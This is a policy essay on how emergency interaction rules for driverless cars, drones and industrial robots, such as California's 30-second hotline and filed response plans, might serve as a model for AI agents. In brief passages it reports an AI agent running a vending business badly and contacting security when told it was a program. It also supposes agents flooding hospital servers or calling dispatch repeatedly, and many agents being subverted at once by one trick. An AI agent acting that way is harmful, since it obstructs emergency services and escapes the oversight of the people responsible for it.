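# Emergency interaction rules for autonomous machines as a model for AI agents

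## What emergency interaction rules are, and the question about AI agents

Emergency interaction rules are legal and technical requirements for how autonomous machines behave around police officers, firefighters, medics, dispatchers and rescuers. Regulators apply them to driverless cars and drones, and standards bodies have written related ones for industrial robots. Each such rule, called an emergency interaction protocol, sets in advance whom emergency personnel can reach, what they may order, and what the machine then does. The rules exist because emergency workers have always relied on being able to shout instructions to a person, and these machines have nobody aboard. AI agents, software systems that act for people through websites, messages and calls, also act without a person present, which raises the question of whether the same kind of rule could work for them.

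An incident in Dallas shows the problem with a physical machine. On 28 May 2026, according to KRLD's *Dallas deputy constable manually moves Waymo to aid fire trucks*, a gas explosion and fire destroyed much of an apartment complex and killed three people. While fire crews were still arriving, deputy constable Jonathan Banda found an empty robotaxi from Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sitting sideways in the street. Body camera footage described in KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (2026) shows Banda telling the car to "go forward" several times and reaching in for the steering wheel. A remote assistant then spoke through the car's speakers and asked him to wait a moment, and more than thirty seconds later reported a problem with the system. When Banda offered to move the car himself, the assistant first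 asked for his agency's name and his badge number. According to FOX 35 Orlando's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*, a Waymo employee unlocked the car remotely, and Banda drove it out of the way. The exchange took about three and a half minutes.

Waymo disputes that the car blocked anything, saying it was halfway through a three-point turn and other traffic was passing freely. Banda remembers another engine coming down the street with hoses. Even by Waymo's account, an officer at a fatal fire spent those minutes dealing with the car.

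Most of what caused delays could have been settled beforehand, and California has tried to do that by statute. According to the text on FindLaw, a driverless-car company must keep a telephone line for emergency officials and answer it within 30 seconds, with a person who knows what its cars are doing. The same limit applies to a voice link in the car. The officials who may use these channels include dispatchers, police officers and first responders. The person who answers must be able to immobilize the car, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs. Officials may also send an emergency geofencing message, an electronic order to keep the fleet out of an area, which the company must relay to its cars within two minutes.

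These duties did not apply in Dallas, Texas, and in California they began only on 1 July 2026. They might not have saved Banda much time. He did reach a human, but the car still did not move, and the statute sets no time limit for moving the car.

### Who writes the rules, and what they can stop

In the United States the states decide whether a car may drive itself on their roads, and California does it by permit. The Legislature passes the statutes, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) writes the regulations, and both bind by law. The permit gives the DMV a hold on a company before the first driverless trip. Under the regulations in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the manufacturer of an ordinary-sized car must log 50,000 test miles with a safety driver, then as many again without one, before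 it applies for commercial deployment. The hold continues afterwards. The DMV can suspend or revoke the permit, and it may not renew or reinstate one, or approve a wider area of operation, unless the manufacturer certifies that it fully complies with the emergency duties. (The certificate is the manufacturer's own word, a weakness worth keeping in mind.)

Drones come under aviation law. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules, which bind anyone who flies, and a pilot who breaks them can be fined or lose their licence. Unlike a fleet permit, the rules let a company fly a small drone low, within the pilot's sight and away from controlled airspace without separate permission for the job, if the aircraft is registered and the pilot is qualified. The FAA can still reject the declaration a maker must first submit that its drones meet the requirements for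 Remote ID, the broadcast by which a drone in flight reports its identity and position. It can also refuse an operator's application to go beyond the standard limits, or close the airspace above a wildfire or disaster.

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. It is written by committees of engineers, largely from the firms that make and use the robots, and is not legally binding on its own. In the European Union, a manufacturer must meet the machinery legislation before selling a robot, and is legally presumed to have done so if it follows a standard that the European Commission has listed for that purpose. For most machines, the manufacturer itself declares that it has complied, though authorities can later order an unsafe product off the market. The American workplace safety agency has no regulation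 specific to robots. It usually gets involved after a robot is installed, through an inspection or an accident, and applies the employer's general duty to keep workers safe.

The robot standard includes the simplest protocol, an emergency stop, which halts a machine at once and overrides its other functions. Anyone who can reach it can use it without identifying themselves. That is tolerable in a factory, where fences and hiring already limit who can get near the button, and where a needless stop loses some production. On a public street, such a button would let any passer-by strand a car. Activists in San Francisco stranded driverless cars in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

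### How California arrived at its rules

The DMV's first rules for driverless cars, which took effect on 2 April 2018, required each manufacturer to give the police an interaction plan, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). So the plans already existed when the trouble started in San Francisco. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had even made a 19-minute training video in which it repeatedly told emergency workers to call a telephone number.

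On 22 January 2023 a firefighter shouted at a Cruise car rolling into a fire scene, banged on its hood, and finally smashed its window to make it stop. On 9 February a Waymo crept towards a charged fire hose while an officer ordered it to "stay" and lit a flare in front of it. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, obtained some 15 fire department reports of this sort. That August, *Why police and firefighters in San Francisco are complaining about driverless cars* (Kerr, 2023) put the department's tally at 55 episodes in six months. Cruise responded that its cars had driven more than three million miles, most of them uneventful. Without a rate per mile or per emergency, the tally cannot show whether these cars obstructed firefighters more often than human drivers do. It is probably also too low, since one firefighter wrote in an incident report that many more cases were going unreported.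 The individual reports do show that the cars failed to respond to yelling, as a human driver who blunders into a fire scene usually would.

Regulators had a problem of their own. The DMV's only formal sanction was to suspend or revoke a permit, which is a drastic answer to a car stuck at an intersection. When Cruise vehicles blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the department negotiated a voluntary halving of the fleet instead. (Cruise lost its driverless permits later that year, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian and the company faced claims that it had misrepresented the crash.)

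The Legislature responded in 2024 with AB 1777, which created the emergency telephone line, the voice link, the geofencing message and the notice of noncompliance, which an officer issues to the company in place of a traffic ticket. On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted regulations that implemented AB 1777 and let the department cut a company's fleet, hours or territory without taking away its permit. SB 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, adds local technicians and fines from July 2028, according to *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a notice from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

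The filed plan came first, but cars still drove into fire scenes. Deadlines and the power to give orders became law six years later, and fines took eight years.

### What an AI agent is, and who answers for it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, websites, messages or calls, with limited human supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines the term in nearly the same way. Unlike a chatbot, which talks to its user, an agent deals with the rest of the world. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives phone calls and online purchases as typical examples. A familiar example today is a personal agent that reads its owner's mail, answers some of it and orders goods on the owner's card.

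Gardhouse and colleagues open with an example in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, and the business lost money. At one point Claude proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. When told it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The sums were trivial, but the example raises the question of whom an outsider should call if an AI agent were doing something dangerous.

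The operator is the company or person legally answerable for a machine or agent in use. A driverless car's operator is easy to identify because one company holds the permit, monitors the fleet and staffs the telephone. An AI agent may have several candidates. Gardhouse and colleagues distinguish the provider of the underlying model, the provider of the system around it, and the deployer who puts it to work, and they argue that agents widen the gaps in what each of these knows about the others. A private user may be a fourth candidate. The model's developer may be able to cut off access without knowing what the agent was doing, while the user knows the task but may be asleep. A rule such as "The operator must answer within 30 seconds" is therefore incomplete for agents until it specifies whether the operator is the developer, the deployer or the user.

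### Who the emergency personnel would be

The rules also need to define who would be interacting with the agent. One answer is the police, firefighters, medics and dispatchers who already respond to emergencies. They would mostly encounter an agent through its effects. For example, an agent that can make phone calls could repeatedly call an emergency dispatch centre, which would be roughly the software equivalent of an autonomous car blocking a street. The dispatcher would want the agent to stop but would know only its phone number.

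The teams that respond to computer security incidents may be a closer fit, whether they work inside the organization under attack or at a national agency such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. If an agent is flooding a hospital's servers or working through its passwords, these teams must halt it, and they will also want its records kept intact. But they see only an account or a network address, whereas Banda at least had a car with a company's name attached. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the think tank Interface, treats this invisibility as a problem for liability law, since people often do not know when they are dealing with an agent or whose it is. The problem is worse for someone trying to stop an agent in the next two minutes.

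Officials of regulated sectors, such as bank supervisors, stock exchanges and electricity grid controllers, have an advantage over the police because they often already hold powers over the firms involved. For example, an American stock exchange can halt trading in a falling market, and the halt applies equally to people and programs. But these officials' powers cover only their own sector, and a general-purpose agent may work across several, booking a flight, moving money and writing to a doctor in one afternoon.

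California's statutory definition of an emergency would cover all of these cases almost unchanged. It describes a sudden, unexpected occurrence that demands immediate action to prevent or limit harm to "life, health, property, or essential public services", and it is not limited to roads. The definition of an official would need rewriting. It is open-ended, but it names only dispatchers, peace officers and first responders, not people like a hospital's network engineer.

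### Who has made the comparison before

Published proposals to give AI agents the emergency duties of driverless cars are hard to find, but a small literature applies other parts of the car rules to agents.

A company designs an automated vehicle for a declared set of conditions, such as places, roads, hours and weather, called its operational design domain. *Elements Of Legislation For Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) is an early example of applying this concept to other AI systems, in this case ones that would govern corporations. For these systems, the relevant conditions are largely legal: the regulations in force and how people and other AI systems interpret them. These conditions are much harder to test against than rain or speed limits.

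*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) comes closer to a filed plan. Developers or deployers would submit a description of the actions an agent may take on its own and the longest sequence it may run before a human steps in. The agent could count its own actions and terminate at the cap. The proposal gives outsiders no way to intervene. If the cap is a hundred actions, nobody affected by the agent can make it stop at the tenth. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability and propose "autonomy certificates" for agents. An article in the newsletter AI Frontiers calls for IDs and registration, so that harm by an agent can be traced to a responsible party. An emergency contact rule would need something like this first, because people can't use a phone line if they don't know whose number to call.

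Interface's brief is the closest related work. It takes the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as a model for AI agents and proposes five levels of autonomy, with responsibility shifting from the user to the developer as the user's control shrinks. The brief acknowledges that cars are physical and do a narrower job than AI agents. It focuses on who pays after harm has happened, and mentions emergency overrides only in a list of controls that clearer liability might encourage developers to build. Liability is a weaker way to get overrides built than a permit, because a developer can weigh the likely damages against the cost of the override and decide to skip it.

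In *Relational Archetypes*, Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet (2026) observe that comparisons of cars and agents have mostly concerned levels of autonomy. They instead sort relationships between people and agents into six types, from passive to confrontational. Their example of confrontation is an agent that deletes online comments against their writers' will. Their examples do not include an official who arrives from outside with authority over a machine that is working for somebody else.

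## The plan an operator files before deployment

The first responder interaction plan is an instruction manual that a driverless-car company writes for police officers, firefighters and medics, who may first encounter the car during an emergency such as a fire. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, the current testing rules, which the department completed in April 2026, lists fifteen things the plan must contain. California DMV's 2018 *Order to Adopt* listed eight and called the document a "law enforcement interaction plan".

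### What California's plan must contain

A firefighter first has to know that the car has no driver. The plan must therefore describe the vehicle and include pictures, diagrams or some other way of identifying it, which the 2018 rules did not require. It must also explain how to approach the car safely and how to tell whether it is driving itself. One sign is a light inside the cabin that comes on when the automated system is engaged. A 2025 statute also permits, but does not require, turquoise marker lamps.

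A light inside the cabin isn't much help to emergency personnel across the street. An earlier draft of the rules would have required an indicator that they could read from outside and that showed when the car was going to stay put. The DMV dropped this requirement, reasoning that vehicle equipment is a federal matter. San Francisco's municipal transportation agency (SFMTA) replied that nothing in the law required the deletion. SFMTA (2025) described a crew that reached an overturned car near a freeway ramp, with injured people inside, and found as many as five or six driverless cars lined up nearby. The crew could not quickly tell whether any of them was about to move, so they put up barriers to protect themselves and their patients. A plan can explain how to check one car by looking inside or talking to the company, but checking six that way takes too long when people are injured, however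 good the instructions are.

The next item is immobilizing the car. The plan must explain how to do it only if the car has an override system, meaning a control that lets emergency personnel stop or move the vehicle themselves. The DMV had originally proposed the instructions for every car. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* lists the objections that changed its mind. Companies that build vehicles without steering wheels or pedals said they could not comply, and other commenters feared that people would misuse override instructions once a company had published them. The second worry is reasonable, since the plan sits on a public website, and published instructions for halting an AI agent would raise it too. Every plan must still explain how to switch off the autonomous mode and how to confirm that it is really off. (In 2018 the company had to explain the switching-off only "if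 possible".)

The 2018 rules had one line on electrical power, about interacting safely with electric and hybrid vehicles. The company must now say where the car's power comes from and how to disconnect it. It must describe any unusual hazards in putting out a fire, and where rescuers may and may not cut into the car's body. It must also explain how to find out whether anyone is inside and how to help them out. The 2018 rules had nothing about passengers, although they covered emergencies involving taxis.

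Two items cover getting the car out of the way. The first covers driving or otherwise removing it from the active part of the road, either alone or with the company's remote staff. The second covers towing, including how to coordinate with those staff and what could go wrong. In 2018 the company only had to explain how to remove the car safely.

The plan must also give the emergency telephone number and the location of the registration, permit and insurance papers. It must describe how to use the voice link in the car, what the remote staff do and when they work, and the conditions in the car's operational design domain. Finally, it must include the manufacturer's address, which the DMV added so that an officer who cannot pull a car over knows where to mail the notice of noncompliance.

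For heavy trucks, the manufacturer must also certify that its driving system and remote staff can recognize and obey police and vehicle inspectors during an inspection, and that the remote staff will not move the truck during an inspection or traffic stop unless an officer directs them to. The car plan contains almost no commitments of this kind. It consists mostly of instructions for emergency personnel, while separate certificates in the permit application cover how the car itself will behave around them.

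### Updates and training

The company must review the plan at least once a year and update it in light of incidents with first responders. The yearly review dates from 2018, but the link to incidents is new and may be the most useful addition, because it obliges the company to look at what went wrong. The DMV first wanted a review every quarter. Companies answered that this would be burdensome and that firefighters would lose track of which version was in effect. The second point is fair, although a company could review its incidents quarterly without publishing a new manual each time. The adopted text requires a new version of the training program, rather than the plan, as proof of review, which looks like a drafting slip.

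The requirement to train emergency personnel is also new. The 2018 rules required a company to train only its own remote operators, though some companies voluntarily did more, as Cruise did with its video. A company must now regularly train first responders in the area where its cars drive. The training must cover what to do with a car stuck in a live traffic lane and, if the cars have an override system, how to use it. The DMV receives the course outline, the dates and the names of the agencies, but does not ask how many firefighters attended or whether any of them could move a car afterwards.

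### Whether anyone approves the plan

The California DMV approves permit applications, which include the plan, for both testing and commercial service. For commercial service, Article 3.8 of the DMV's *Order to Adopt* for deployment requires a copy of a plan that meets the same list of requirements, and no car may enter service until the department has approved the application. The department's statement of reasons refers to the "approved" plan.

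The regulations list fifteen topics that a plan must cover but don't test its quality, so a company that covered all fifteen badly would satisfy the wording. The DMV can refuse a permit if it finds that a company's operations pose an unreasonable risk of death or injury, but it would be hard to reach that finding because of a confusing diagram. It is probably more accurate to say that the DMV receives plans and can send back incomplete ones than to say that it approves them.

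The department scrutinizes the safety case more closely and may bring in outside experts to review it. The safety case is the company's structured argument that its vehicles are safe enough. It has to cover interactions with first responders, so reviewers could in principle examine the subject there. SFMTA was not optimistic, predicting that every applicant would state that its system was designed to interact safely and lawfully with first responders. Meanwhile, San Francisco's police still had to station a motorcycle officer directly in front of each driverless car along a motorcade route, because the cars did not reliably follow whistles and hand signals.

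The people who will use the plan have even less say in it. The California Highway Patrol gets a copy by email within ten business days after the DMV approves a testing application. Local police and fire departments get a web address at least ten business days before testing starts. If the company later makes a change that materially affects how responders deal with the car, it must send the revised plan to the DMV and the Highway Patrol before running cars with the change, but the text does not require it to wait for a reply. An early draft of the 2018 rules would have required companies to coordinate their testing with local authorities, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018). The final rules replaced this requirement with written notice.

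The 2026 rules let the DMV suspend a company's driverless testing permit for failing to make the disclosures in the plan. This ground may be an accident of renumbering, because an early draft of the same clause was about telling passengers what personal data the car collects. Such an error would make little practical difference, since the DMV can suspend a permit for any violation of the testing rules.

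### Arizona and Texas

In Arizona, the state plays a larger part in drafting the plan. Its Department of Public Safety maintains a protocol with guidelines on what companies must tell police and other first responders, including contact details for insurance and citations, as required by the Arizona Legislature's *Department of public safety; law enforcement protocols; law enforcement interaction plan*. Companies then submit plans that follow the protocol, which should make the plans easier to compare because they all cover the same points. Before revising the protocol, the department must give the companies notice and a chance to comment. The statute names other police agencies as partners in the work, but not fire departments.

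In Texas, a commercial operator files its plan with the Department of Public Safety and gets a separate authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV), according to TxDMV's information sheet for police, *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026). TxDMV may act against an authorized company only if its vehicle operates in a way that could cause serious bodily injury. That might cover a car that blocks an ambulance, but almost certainly not a useless plan by itself. Privately used automated cars are exempt from all these rules.

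Texas improves on California in one respect by collecting the plans in one place, while California leaves each company to host its own. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) is a single web page that had eighteen plans from sixteen companies as of 27 February 2026. Anyone can easily compare plans, and a fire captain can find a newly arrived company's plan without knowing the company's web address.

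Waymo's plan was on that page three months before the Dallas explosion, and deputy constable Banda still struggled to get the car out of the street. That doesn't prove the plan was bad. An officer at a fatal fire won't look up a manual, so a plan can only help through training beforehand.

### The drone plan, and how much it used to be worth

Under European drone rules, by contrast, a better emergency plan once earned the operator lighter regulation. For flights outside the standard limits, an operator usually applies to its national aviation authority with a risk assessment called SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment). JARUS (Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems), a group of aviation regulators, wrote the method and published version 2.0 in 2019.

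The operator starts with a ground risk class, a number that reflects how much harm the drone could do to people below, based on its size and where it flies. The operator then adds or subtracts points for its safety measures and combines the result with the risk of hitting another aircraft to get an assurance level from I to VI. The authority demands more evidence at higher levels.

In version 2.0 the emergency response plan was one of the safety measures that changed the score. Consider a delivery drone up to a metre across, flying over a town beyond its pilot's sight. Its ground risk class starts at 5. If the operator has taken no other measures and the airspace is fairly quiet, the plan alone has this effect:

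| Quality of the emergency response plan | Points | Final ground risk class | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or low | +1 | 6 | V |
| Medium | 0 | 5 | IV |
| High | −1 | 4 | III |

At level V, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects the drone to have a type certificate, the kind of design approval that an airliner needs. At level IV, it accepts a lighter design review. A better document could therefore save an operator very large engineering costs.

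JARUS set conditions on the grades, none of which California requires. For a medium grade, the plan had to define what counts as an emergency and what each crew member does. The operator also had to rehearse the plan in a tabletop exercise, where staff talk through a simulated emergency, and keep records of who had been trained. For a high grade, the operator had to show that the plan would significantly reduce the number of people at risk, and an outside party had to validate this claim. Any organization with a role in the plan, such as a fire service, also had to have agreed to it.

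Version 2.5, which JARUS published in 2024, abolished the points. The emergency response plan is now part of the required operating procedures, and a good one no longer lowers the ground risk class. The old scoring was generous. The best plan scored two points better than the worst, as much as an operator could earn with a parachute proven to the highest standard, even though a parachute softens the impact and a plan mostly starts to matter after the drone has come down. Still, the points gave operators a reason to pay for rehearsals and outside review, and they have less reason to do so now that a plan is simply required.

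In the United States, the FAA proposed its own rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight, Part 108, in August 2025. Smaller operations would need a permit, and larger or riskier ones would need a certificate. Certificate holders would also need a safety management system, a formal programme for finding and controlling hazards. The FAA's general rules for these systems call for an emergency response plan wherever emergency procedures are necessary. The plan covers who takes charge, what each employee does, and how it fits with other organizations' plans. It is for the operator's own staff, so a firefighter at a drone crash would not learn from it how to disconnect the battery.

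### Freeing a person from a robot

A person caught by the arm is the industrial robot emergency that most needs written instructions. An emergency stop doesn't free the person and can make things worse, because a robot that halts with its brakes on keeps holding whatever it has pinned. Since at least its 2011 edition, ISO 10218 has therefore required manufacturers to make the arm movable without drive power in an emergency. Where practicable, one person should be able to move it alone. The manufacturer must include instructions for this and staff training recommendations in the manual.

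The manual must also warn that when someone releases the brakes on a heavy arm, gravity may pull it down, possibly onto the person they are trying to free. Rescuers can't work out details like this on the spot, but the manufacturer already knows them, which is the best argument for requiring plans of any kind.

The robot instructions go to the employer that buys the machine, and the standard does not require anyone to file them with a fire department. This mostly makes sense in a factory, where the people nearest to the victim are co-workers the employer can train. Driverless cars and drones operate around strangers, so their instructions have to reach people outside the company.

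### Whether compulsory planning works

All these rules are based on the assumption that an organization behaves differently once it has to write a plan. The best evidence on this comes from fourteen American states that, during the 1990s, had laws requiring factories to plan how to cut their use or release of toxic chemicals. A factory had to study its processes, set goals and write down how it might meet them, but it generally did not have to carry out the plan.

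Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) tested whether these laws had any effect. It used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants from the Toxics Release Inventory, the federal register to which factories report their releases, and compared changes over time at plants that came under a planning law with changes at plants that did not. Releases fell by roughly 30 per cent more at the plants that had to plan, and these plants were also more likely to adopt measures that prevent pollution at its source. The effect lasted about six years.

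That is a large effect for a law that only requires paperwork. The usual explanation is that managers who had to look at their waste found cheap ways to reduce it. The result calls for some caution because the factories reported their own figures, and states that passed planning laws may have differed from the others in ways the comparison did not capture. The effect also faded after six years, which suggests that the easy savings ran out or that writing the plan became routine.

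How much of this applies to driverless cars depends on what the planning involves. A factory's plan covered its own conduct, and using less solvent saved it money. A first responder plan mostly describes a finished car to outsiders. An engineer who has to write down how a firefighter can disconnect the battery may notice that the switch is badly placed, but nothing obliges the company to move it. The annual review of incidents is closer to what Bennear studied because it requires the company to examine its own failures, so if planning rules improve driverless cars, the improvement will probably come from that review.

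The sociologist Lee Clarke takes a much darker view of plans in *Mission Improbable* (1999). Clarke studied plans for cleaning up large oil spills, evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident, and protecting civilians in a nuclear war. Nobody had ever done these things successfully at that scale, so the planners had no experience to draw on, but they wrote detailed plans anyway. Clarke calls these plans "fantasy documents" and argues that their real function was to persuade regulators and the public that the organization had the danger under control.

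BP's 2009 oil-spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico ran to nearly 600 pages, and the federal regulator approved it. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, the Associated Press reviewed the plan and found that it listed walruses, sea otters and seals among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, although none of them live there. One of the wildlife experts it named had died in 2005. Three other oil companies' Gulf plans also listed walruses, which suggests that the companies had copied from the same template without anyone reading the result.

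In its plan, BP also claimed that it and its contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. Federal scientists later estimated that skimming boats collected about 3 per cent of the oil from the whole 87-day spill. That is around 150,000 barrels, less than a third of what BP claimed it could recover in a single day.

A regulator's approval doesn't guarantee that a plan works, so California's vagueness about approval matters somewhat less than it first appears to. A more careful review would help only if the DMV checked the plan against a real car or asked a fire crew to try it.

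But Clarke's argument is weaker for driverless cars than for oil spills. The fantasy documents Clarke describes concern rare catastrophes, whereas robotaxis commonly get in firefighters' way. A fire department can test a plan's instructions in ten minutes in a car park with one of the company's cars. Clarke's criticism would apply much more strongly to a plan for an emergency that nobody has yet experienced.

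### The letter of July 2026

On 8 July 2026, eight years after California first required plans, the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote to developers of driverless cars, criticizing how the vehicles behaved at emergencies. NHTSA (2026) reported "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders over the preceding months. Cars had driven straight into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to recognize flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency rejected any defence that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the problem a "functional insufficiency" in the technology. It said it would meet with the developers by the end of the month.

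The letter doesn't show that the plans failed, because it doesn't show what would have happened without them. Like San Francisco's 2023 tally, it gives no rate, and it also doesn't give the number of incidents. It covers the whole country, including states with no planning rule. There are also far more of these cars than there used to be. Driverless testing had only just become legal in California in 2018, but by September 2025 Waymo was providing over a million passenger trips a month there, according to the California State Assembly. The number of incidents could therefore rise steeply even if each encounter went better than before.

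The remedy also does not match the complaint. NHTSA mostly describes cars failing to perceive or react to what is in front of them. A first responder plan helps only once a car is already in the way and someone has to deal with it, so even a very good plan would not make a car notice a flare.

A fair test would measure how long emergency personnel take to clear a stopped car, and compare departments that have had the company's training with those that have not. San Francisco has reported waiting up to 90 minutes for a company's staff to reach stranded cars, but a single worst case is weak evidence of what plans or training achieve. An early draft of the 2026 rules would have made companies state how quickly they could retrieve a stranded car and with how many people. The DMV removed that requirement after companies said the figures change too often.

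In late July 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. The bill would require NHTSA to set minimum safety standards for how automated vehicles interact with first responders, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

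## Identifying the machine and reaching its operator

Few firefighters will have read a company's plan before one of its cars blocks them, but any of them can make a phone call. California's contact rule, in force since 1 July 2026, is meant to ensure that someone who can help answers the call.

### The 30-second line

Suppose a fire crew tells its dispatcher that a driverless car has stopped in front of a hydrant. The dispatcher calls the company's emergency number, which is free for public agencies to call. The company must staff the line whenever one of its cars is on a public road. Under the statute on FindLaw, a remote operator with "situational awareness" of all the company's cars must answer within 30 seconds, so a recorded menu or a receptionist wouldn't be enough. The statute doesn't define "situational awareness", but it presumably means that the operator can see where each car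 is and what it is doing.

A crew standing beside the car can use its voice link instead, under the same time limit. The company should already know which car the crew is calling from, whereas a dispatcher on the telephone has to describe the car, which is harder when several identical cars are on the same street. Heavy commercial trucks need the telephone line but not the voice link.

The company can help only if it knows what its cars are doing, so the California DMV requires it to monitor them continuously over a network with a backup, and to explain what happens if the connection fails. The company must also have a way to give a police officer the owner's or operator's details. The regulations are looser than the statute in requiring awareness of "the autonomous vehicle" rather than of all the company's vehicles, which would matter if ten of them stopped together.

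The person who responds can still make a mistake. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a federal investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information.

California's deadline for answering calls is strict on paper. It applies to every call, even during disasters, and the DMV can restrict or suspend the permit of a company that breaks the rule. American 911 centres, by comparison, generally aim to answer 90 per cent of calls within 15 seconds. But California's deadline covers only the time taken to answer, so an operator who picks up in ten seconds has met it even if finding the right car then takes half an hour.

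The regulations also set no minimum number of remote assistants, but a company must describe how it decides how many to have available.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

Six months before the rule took effect, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo already had a hotline for first responders. Traffic lights began to go dark at about noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and they wait until someone replies.

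This worked for several hours. But at about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and replies slowed, according to the company's filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026). Some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to the depot.

Between noon and 11 pm, the fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. Only 829 Waymos were in the area at any point, so some must have stopped more than once, and the several accounts that reported more than 1,500 stalled cars were mistaken. The count is meant to cover stops in which a car could not proceed without outside help, but Waymo says that some were ordinary traffic delays. In more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve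 the car in the others, about 63 in all. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported that Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

Despite those figures, Waymo's hotline served the city's dispatchers poorly that evening. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing in March 2026 that her staff had called it 31 times. One call spent 53 minutes on hold. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Mayor Daniel Lurie then tried Waymo's executives and got through almost at once. The California State Assembly adds that Lurie reached the chief executive and demanded that the company take its cars off the streets.

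The delays hindered emergency crews. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority found that a Waymo had held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and that others had blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Carroll complained that the city's emergency workers had become "default roadside assistance" and had moved many of the cars. Waymo knew of only two that they had moved. Both sides may be sincere, since Waymo probably missed some of what happened to its cars while it wasn't answering its phone.

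Waymo took responsibility for the communication failures and said that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline. This suggests that the same staff were handling both stalled cars and calls from emergency dispatchers. California's rule does little to prevent a repeat, because it requires remote operations staff to answer the telephone, and they may also be handling requests from the cars. A company could reserve some of these staff for calls from officials, but the rule doesn't require this.

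Most of the improvements in Waymo's filing reduce the number of requests its cars send or catch a surge early. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer requests. An internal alert goes off when requests about dead signals surge. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives said they had improved staffing for major incidents but couldn't say how many people they had added, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

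The robotics researcher Missy Cummings did not consider the blackout unusual. "California loses power all the time," she told Axios for *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Another expert in the article, Koopman, suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. Drills seem like an inexpensive way to discover problems such as a 53-minute hotline queue.

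### How many people it takes to answer

Engineers worked out the mathematics of busy telephone lines more than a century ago, and the basic formula is simple:

load = calls per hour × hours per call

The load is the average number of staff who are busy at once. Suppose a company's machines fail 200 times a day, independently of one another, and each call takes ten minutes, or a sixth of an hour. That is about 8.3 calls an hour, so the load is 8.3 × 1/6, or about 1.4 people. The company needs a few more people than that because calls sometimes bunch up by chance. With five on duty, the standard queueing formula for randomly timed calls predicts that fewer than 2 callers in 100 would have to wait at all, so five people could comfortably staff a 30-second line for the whole fleet.

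If 100,000 machines failed within an hour because of one power cut or faulty software update, the load would be 100,000 × 1/6, or about 16,700 people. The same five employees, working around the clock, would need about 139 days to handle that hour's calls.

To work out how many operators it needs, a company has to know both its average failure rate and how many machines could fail at the same time for the same reason. KQED reported that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. If each operator handles one request at a time, a queue forms once more than about 2 per cent of the fleet needs help at once. That staffing is probably enough on a normal day, but it evidently wasn't enough during a blackout.

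City supervisors were especially unhappy that some of these operators are in the Philippines. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas, and that signals take about 250 milliseconds to travel between them and the cars, compared with 150 for domestic staff. The extra tenth of a second can't explain a 53-minute hold, though it could matter to someone guiding a moving car. For emergency planning, it matters more that all seven companies Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Without that number, outsiders can't do the multiplication above.

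Hiring won't solve the problem at the extreme, since no company will keep 16,700 people on standby. Either the machines have to need help less often, or one call has to cover many machines. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Helping each car separately may not work then, because someone has to decide which one moves first. Similarly, when dispatchers have to call about individual cars, a single order covering the whole area could replace dozens of calls.

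AI agents are likely to fail together even more often than cars do. Thousands of them may run on the same model, so a bad update or a successful trick can affect all of them within minutes, even if they are in different cities and on different power grids.

### Remote ID, the drone's licence plate

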